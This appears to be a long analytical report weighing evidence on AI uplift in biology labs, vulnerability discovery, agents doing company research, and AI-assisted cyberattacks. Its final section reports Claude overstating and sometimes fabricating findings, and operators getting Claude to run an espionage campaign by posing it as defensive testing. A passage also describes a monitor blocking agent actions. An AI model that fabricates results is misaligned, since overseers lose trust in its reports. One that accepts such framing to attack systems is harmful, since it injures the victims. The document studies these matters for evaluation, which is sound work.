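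Participants may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although an expert would ask to see a picture of a struggling cell culture. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have helped. A novice may also lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Benchmark questions avoid this problem because experts write them in technical language and include the relevant details.

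Some of the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reanalysed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. That task begins with choosing materials, which can be done entirely at a computer. According to the original data, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so nearly all the failures appeared to come from the hands-on work.

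However, many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) that the original data implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

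If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have finished the task. The actual rate was 16%, and the internet group's was 18%. Better advice could have nearly doubled success at this task, but that is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The estimate also covers only one task in the sequence. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that the null result reflects a permanent barrier of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, because part of the barrier was model errors that developers have apparently since fixed.

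### Novices or experts

Critics often say that these trials test the wrong people by recruiting novices. People with training can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so a model may become useful to them long before it helps novices. Developers who wait until novices succeed may therefore recognise the risk too late. Past attackers also tended to have training. People with graduate degrees ran the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US Army biodefence scientist.

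But novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would cause mass harm if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. For the two groups to add equally to the risk, AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's. That is possible if novices gain almost nothing, which is roughly what many sceptics believe. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and so is the assumption that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause harm.

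The arithmetic makes both groups worth testing, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts. OpenAI's trial gives weak evidence that experts gain more, but it used written answers and an old model. Experts are harder to test because they differ so much from one another. A crossover trial could reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and comparing each person's two results. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now. He expects the most serious cases, such as teams of experts working on new threats, to be much harder to study, partly because there is no established protocol to measure success against.

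### Other objections

A trial's models are out of date by the time its results are published. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, which ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. As of late 2026, no laboratory trial of that year's models appears to have reported results, and Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the sequence in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many failures might have come from bad advice.

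The METR author proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check how reliable the faster tests that developers run on each release are. This trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. He considers staff scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. His plan assumes that a developer can still tighten safeguards if a trial has worrying results, which is not possible for an open-weight model.

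It is also getting harder to keep the control group from using AI. Search engines now answer questions with AI, and AI writes many of the pages they find. If half the control group got the full benefit of a model, a true gain of 10 percentage points would look like 5. This does not explain Active Site's result, because Active Site blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Only four of the 76 controls reported using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The ban on asking people for help is a bigger departure from real life. A future trial could let both groups post on forums or write to specialists, and access to the model would still be the only difference between them.

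Tests with harmless stand-ins may also misjudge how much AI would help someone build a dangerous virus. Active Site says that the virus in its trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone with harmful aims would have to obtain the supplies and combine the tasks. It is unclear whether these differences lead the trial to understate or overstate AI's effect. Acquiring materials and organising a project involve a lot of reading and planning, for which AI was most useful in the written trials. But a harder virus might demand more of the physical skill that AI did little to improve. Even so, most of the forecasters thought that success at the stand-in tasks would correlate with success at building a more dangerous virus.

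### Trials that would settle more

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the controls completed the core sequence. A trial the size of Active Site's would detect a gap that large about 95% of the time. If the researchers had registered the measure in advance and a second laboratory found a similar result, it would be very hard to argue that AI helps only with written work. The transcripts should also show that participants succeeded at the points where they followed a model's advice.

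A convincing negative result takes more people, because the whole confidence interval has to lie below the effect that would worry decision-makers, and a finding of "no significant difference" does not guarantee that. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of controls succeeded, researchers would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. If more time or somewhat easier tasks raised the controls' success rate to 30%, about 76 per group would be enough. Active Site had groups of that size, so choosing tasks of the right difficulty could help as much as recruiting hundreds more people.

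Participants would also need to be good at using AI, have practised using it on laboratory problems, and have access to current models with safeguards off. A third group could have a human tutor. If the tutor raised the success rate and the models did not, the researchers would know that good advice helps with these tasks and that the models had failed to give it. If neither raised it, the researchers would learn little about AI from the trial.

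## Vulnerabilities found in real software

Exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges use prepared targets, but a model can also search software that people actually use. Sometimes it finds a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Google's Big Sleep agent found its first zero-day in real software in late 2024.

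Finding a zero-day is strong evidence of capability because the model had no published answer to memorise. The software's maintainers can also reproduce the flaw and decide whether it matters, and they usually have no stake in the model's reputation. A model without the skill could hardly produce a confirmed zero-day unless it made so many reports that a few were bound to be right, so the number of false reports matters as much as the number of true ones.

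The new flaws that AI tools find are of familiar kinds. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that AI tools find more such errors than any earlier tools did, but that he has not seen one report a new kind of error.

Most of the evidence from real software is about finding flaws, which is only the first step in an attack. An attacker must also turn the flaw into a working exploit, reach a machine that runs the software, get past its other defences and achieve something there.

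### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could search important software with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were high or critical.

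Outsiders cannot check most of that total because Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws, which would help attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company is asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it publishes the details of a finding, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

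More is public about the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. The dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gave these figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

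The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, including flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms review the most serious candidates first, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 they haven't reviewed. Maintainers received 3,225 findings that had no outside review.

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact, although a slow one. The low number of patches is only weak evidence that the reports are poor, since many maintainers are volunteers and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Claude's severity ratings are a bigger problem. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

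Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public register of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would also produce a low rate of exploitation, because attackers have less use for flaws that defenders find and fix first. The low rate is weak evidence of what an attacker with the same model could do.

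### A better model or more searching

Epoch AI looked for Glasswing's effect in public records from 21 notable organisations. In April 2026, the organisations recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview.

However, the credits also paid for far more searching. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes every member as using the model at large scale within weeks, and OpenAI was funding similar work through its Daybreak programme. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. If the number of flaws found grows with the square root of effort, because the easy ones turn up first, then thirteen times as much searching with an unchanged model would produce 3.6 times as many flaws (√13 ≈ 3.6), which is the whole of the increase in May.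 The true relationship is unknown, and without figures for how much these organisations searched before and after April, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra funding.

Mozilla's results come closer to a comparison of models. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is more impressive because Mozilla used Opus 4.6 first, when the easier flaws were still there to find. But Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time.

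### What happened at curl

The best-known test of whether Mythos Preview finds flaws that other tools miss is its scan of curl. In the eight to ten months before that scan, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. If Mythos Preview were far better than those tools at finding flaws, it should still have found a good number.

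On 6 May 2026 the maintainers received a report covering 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg says three were false positives and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the model might be a little better than earlier tools, but not by enough to make a significant difference.

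Epoch AI infers that earlier models had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl. This is doubtful, because curl still had many flaws. The project expected to have published about 30 vulnerabilities for the year by the end of June, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* puts the number confirmed by November at 81. Some of the later ones may be in new code, but most probably aren't, so the May scan probably missed dozens of flaws. Someone outside the project ran that scan, and a longer search might have found more. The result is good evidence that one pass with Mythos Preview does not transform the security of a well-tested program, but weaker evidence about how the model compares with older ones given equal effort.

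A second batch, of 45 reported vulnerabilities in curl, arrived in November from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The scanner's "true positive rate" depends heavily on who judges the reports and what they are asked. It was 91% if a correct report is one that identifies any real problem, but 11% if the report has to identify a vulnerability. The curl project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure.

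### Small models and the same flaws

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gave the models, most of them open-weight, only the relevant code. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs just $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained it fully. Another model gave a perfect assessment of the FreeBSD flaw but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

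After a reader objected that a useful tool must also recognise sound code, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function. In three runs each, the models had flagged the flawed version all 18 times, but they also flagged the repaired version 12 times out of 18. A flag was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the flawed version as on the repaired one, which makes it very weak evidence of a flaw.

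These error rates would make the model impractical for searching a whole codebase. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 functions contain a flaw. The model would flag all 10, along with about 6,660 sound functions, so only one flag in 667 would be right. Repaired code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the flawed version, but even if the model wrongly flagged only 5% of sound functions, just one flag in 51 would be right. The cheapest model could read all of curl, perhaps two million tokens, for about 22 cents. The main cost is paying people to check the flags. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version of the function, so a small model need not have this problem, although three runs on one function are weak evidence.

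Showing a model the relevant code fairly tests whether it can recognise a flaw, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself. Fort concedes that the results are an upper bound on how these models would do in an autonomous scan, partly because some prompts hinted at what to look for. He replies that a good scaffold also narrows the search before the model examines a function closely. That is true, but a scaffold has to select the function without being given the flaw's location, whereas Fort could select it because Anthropic had already published the location.

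AISLE's record on whole codebases is better evidence. Since mid-2025 its system has found 15 publicly registered vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, including all 12 in a single security release. In one case AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it, according to an earlier review by VulnCheck. AISLE claims that on the public record it matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days, though many of Anthropic's findings are not yet public. Serious flaws in well-tested software can therefore be found without Mythos Preview. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, inside a system built by its own security experts, so its results don't show that small open models are sufficient.

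The models in Fort's test also did not produce an exploit. They reasoned sensibly about how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the main practical obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. Epoch AI, whose index put Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend in building exploits, thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in making fewer false reports and judging severity better. Garrity's comparison with the maintainers' ratings gives some reason to doubt that it judges severity better.

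### FrontierCyber and OpenAI's own tests

FrontierCyber, another test suite from Irregular, gives two models the same real targets. It contains 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular predicts how hard each challenge will be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
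| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |

The overall difference is far too large to be luck. If both models have the same price per token, successful runs also cost substantially less with Astra, so a bigger budget probably doesn't explain its lead. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that people are poor at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model. The zero score on Elite challenges is weaker evidence if there were few of them. With only five, a model that could solve 30% of such challenges would still fail all five 17% of the time.

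Some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability, while others require a new one (a zero-day). Astra found several zero-days that Sol did not. One was in a widely used database system and let Astra run its own code on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

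OpenAI reports similar discoveries, including the two zero-days that Astra used during the test on recent browser flaws. In assessments led by OpenAI's experts, Astra also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. These assessments produced working exploits, which most Glasswing reports do not include. However, it is unclear from the term "expert-led" how much the experts steered the model, which matters for the claim that models can attack on their own.

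The people who confirmed these findings had different degrees of independence:

| Findings | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source projects | Mostly six security firms engaged by Anthropic; maintainers have patched 629 |
| Both batches of reports on curl | curl's maintainers |
| AISLE's vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | OpenSSL's maintainers |
| Zero-days in FrontierCyber | Irregular, working with OpenAI; disclosure was under way |
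| Zero-days in OpenAI's tests | OpenAI; disclosure of the two browser flaws was under way |

A working exploit is hard to fake, so the zero-days from Irregular and OpenAI are probably real. The maintainers' assessment would still be useful, because they can say whether a flaw was already known and whether it affects the software in normal use.

### A study that would separate the model from the money

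A direct test would give older and newer models the same current code at the same time. It might compare Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and a small open model on perhaps 40 projects, some already searched heavily and others hardly at all. The researchers would tune a scaffold for each model with equal care, then run every model at several budgets, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per project. Equal dollar budgets would let a cheap model search more widely, which is the advantage Fort claims for it.

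Reviewers should not know which model wrote a report. Someone would have to put every report into the same short format, because models have recognisable styles that could identify them even with the name removed. The reviewers would sort the reports into vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, duplicates and mistakes, and maintainers would make the final decision on those classed as vulnerabilities.

The study would also have to include the cost of checking each model's false reports. Suppose two models each run a search that costs $1,000, and checking a report costs $200. The first submits 200 reports, of which 10 are real vulnerabilities, for a total cost of $41,000, or $4,100 per vulnerability. The second submits 10 reports, of which eight are real, for a total of $3,000, or $375 per vulnerability. A count of vulnerabilities alone would favour the first model.

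If Opus 4.6 with $10,000 found most of what Mythos Preview found with $1,000, the newer model would mainly have made the search cheaper, and Glasswing's spending could account for much of the spike in 2026. If Mythos Preview kept finding serious flaws that Opus 4.6 missed at every budget, a new ability would explain more of the spike. Running the small model in the same way would test AISLE's claim, this time without anyone telling the model where to look.

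## Records of AI agents' work inside companies

A software maintainer can confirm whether a reported flaw is real, but in most jobs an agent's success is harder to confirm. The closest evidence on unsupervised work therefore comes from records of ordinary jobs. AI companies publish the most detailed records, because their researchers hand tasks to coding agents all day. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

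### What ordinary work adds and what it loses

METR's usual tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the results. Inside a company, a researcher may not know exactly what they want until they see a first attempt, the agent's code has to fit with code that other people are changing, and a badly launched training run can waste a lot of computing time. An agent that handles these conditions has shown an ability that a task suite can't test.

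Researchers mostly give agents tasks they expect them to manage, so these records don't cover a controlled sample of tasks. The company also decides what counts as success and which figures to publish. It may want to look advanced to investors and safe to regulators, so it is hard to guess whether its figures overstate or understate what the agents can do.

### OpenAI's success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that agents' estimated success rate had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют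 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Its rows include both broad categories and specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

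Part of this spread may come from measuring difficulty by human time. Someone who monitors a training run for three hours may spend most of that time waiting, while someone who writes inference code for three hours is programming the whole time.

OpenAI said in September that it then judged success using an AI classifier, which looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded many open-ended tasks, where success is hardest to establish and where agents seem weakest. Small classifier errors can also distort the results. If agents succeeded 40% of the time and the classifier counted one failure in ten as a success, the measured success rate would be 46%.

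In the September analysis, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If the same were true of October's 35% success rate, the unaided rate would be below 18%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures and describes those successes as work that agents completed on their own, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

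Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If staff delegated only monitoring, at 79%, and inference code, at 25%, an increase in monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to half would raise the overall rate from 36% to 52% with the same model. Some shift of this kind did happen, since OpenAI's September post lists monitoring and technical help among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

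The change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the success rate. In the same two-task example, monitoring would have to rise from 0% to 39% of tasks to lift the rate from 25% to 46%. A change in the mix can also hide progress, because researchers who trust a better model may give it harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could separate the effect of the mix from the model's improvement by applying October's success rate for each type of task to March's mix and calculating the overall rate.

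Researchers find the agents useful. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. But they may still have to check the agents' work, since TechRadar reports that tasks that seem finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

People still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

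### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company records contradict the time horizons people infer from benchmarks. Using data published by both companies, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

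The best reply is that the two scales define human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam himself cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own researchers, this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The benchmark side of the comparison is also indirect, because Naam relies on a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's general capabilities index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. An error of five points would double or halve the gap.

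The choice of success rate matters as well. METR's curve, fitted through OpenAI's two published rates at the midpoints of their time brackets (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

These figures are rough because each curve is based on only two rounded percentages and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. A more varied mix of tasks would also flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if agents' reliability on each kind of task stayed the same. Still, the pattern suggests that agents became much more likely to complete a long task, but that the length of task they can complete reliably hardly increased.

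Naam is therefore right about the claim that matters for unsupervised work, which requires high reliability. His evidence does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, and METR had warned against reading its horizons as lengths of ordinary work. The company records do show that a benchmark horizon should not be used to forecast how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over.

### The share of work that Claude "leads"

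Anthropic grades its AI research work on an R&D Automation Index that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

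The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counts how often agents finish tasks and Anthropic grades how much of the work Claude can take on. The rapid rise may also exaggerate the improvement. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it to AL4.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. A model rating work may miss the same mistakes it missed while doing the work. Anthropic could find out how often people agree with the models by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

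Even work that Claude leads is supervised, and much of that supervision is automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks their actions before they take effect. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. A block does not prove that the agent was about to do damage, and the count excludes any harmful action the monitor missed. But such a log begins to record damaging mistakes, which success rates alone leave out.

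### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to extracts on the blog thezvi.

METR mainly compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

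METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. Naam cites a different analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

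The comparison also depends on the earlier period being typical. METR gives reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have been slower. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

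METR treated the employees' own estimates as very weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff put their productivity with the newest internal model at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. They answered quickly, and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing. Technical workers in a separate survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains.

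Outsiders can't check much of the investigation. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

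METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't see most of the reasons for them. Its record gives some grounds for trust. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies provide it with access and tokens. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was willing to conclude that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that the finding merely reflects their expectations.

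### Why faster research does not show unsupervised work

Suppose a research project takes ten days, six for writing code and four for choosing the experiment and interpreting the result. An agent cuts the coding to one day, with the researcher directing and checking it throughout. The project now takes five days, so research is twice as fast, but the agent has done nothing unsupervised. Anthropic staff likewise told METR that the acceleration there came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

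Help with one part of the work can speed up the whole project only so much. If coding took no time, the project would still take four days, so research would be only 2.5 times as fast. A much larger speedup would suggest that agents were also helping to choose and interpret experiments, though people might still be checking the agents' work.

Counts of code measure autonomy even less directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a personal analysis, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the doubling measures what researchers get done with agents, not what agents could do without them.

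### Agents given a whole research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested unsupervised research more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for the conference.

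The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, most of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both also spent less than half of their budget for model use.

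The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. No human researchers were given the same six days for comparison, and the original authors had taken months. A person might also have failed to produce a good paper in that time, but probably would not have stopped with most of the budget left. A second run on one paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in similar ways, so the result does not seem specific to one model, though newer models may do better.

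The results are consistent with OpenAI's records, in which agents handle much of the routine work but people supply most of the ideas. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving results on well-defined measures, agents could speed it up a great deal without getting better at choosing research questions.

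### Records that would count

A company could learn much more from its records if it stopped letting staff choose which tasks the agents get. Researchers would list their upcoming tasks, with a goal and a time estimate for each, before anyone decided who would do them. The company would then randomly assign some tasks to an agent alone and the rest to a researcher working with an agent. With 200 agent-only tasks, a success rate near 46% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the rate dropped to 20% under random assignment, much of the recorded success would have come from researchers' skill at picking suitable tasks. For dangerous or very expensive tasks, such as launching a large training run, the company would need to use small-scale copies.

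The company would also have to log every human intervention, including what the person did and how long it took, because a count alone is not enough. Kirgis and colleagues recorded three interventions: they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for clearer writing. The bug fix is little evidence of the agent's ability, but the request for clearer writing corrected a weakness in its work. Time matters because an agent that saves four hours but needs three hours of checking has done little unsupervised work, even if its final result is perfect.

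People outside the company should grade the results without knowing whether an agent worked alone. They could check a month later whether anyone had to repair or discard the work, which would catch mistakes missed at first. Anthropic has already committed to bringing in outside evaluators, who could draw the random sample and do the grading. Success rates and minutes of human help reveal little about how companies train their models, so companies would have less reason to redact them.

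## Reports of cyberattacks carried out with AI

Criminals and spies also use AI agents, but they don't publish success rates. The evidence comes from the companies that supply the models, security firms that find attackers' servers, and victims. In the attacks below, people chose the targets or set the goals, so the harmful intent was human, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

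Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

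The operators built software that split each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude, and they told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and decided which data to take. They made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary.

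In one example from the full report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, Claude did 86–99% of the work in these examples. But people made the decisions to escalate, so their share would be much larger by a different measure.

How much these approvals mattered depends on how often the operators rejected or changed Claude's plans, which Anthropic did not publish. The operators probably did not simply approve every plan, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic calls these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

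The 80–90% figure is an inference from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Several requests per second is too fast for someone to have typed each one, but an ordinary script can match that rate, so the speed shows automation but not whether Claude or the operators' software decided what to do next. Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publication, changing its claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

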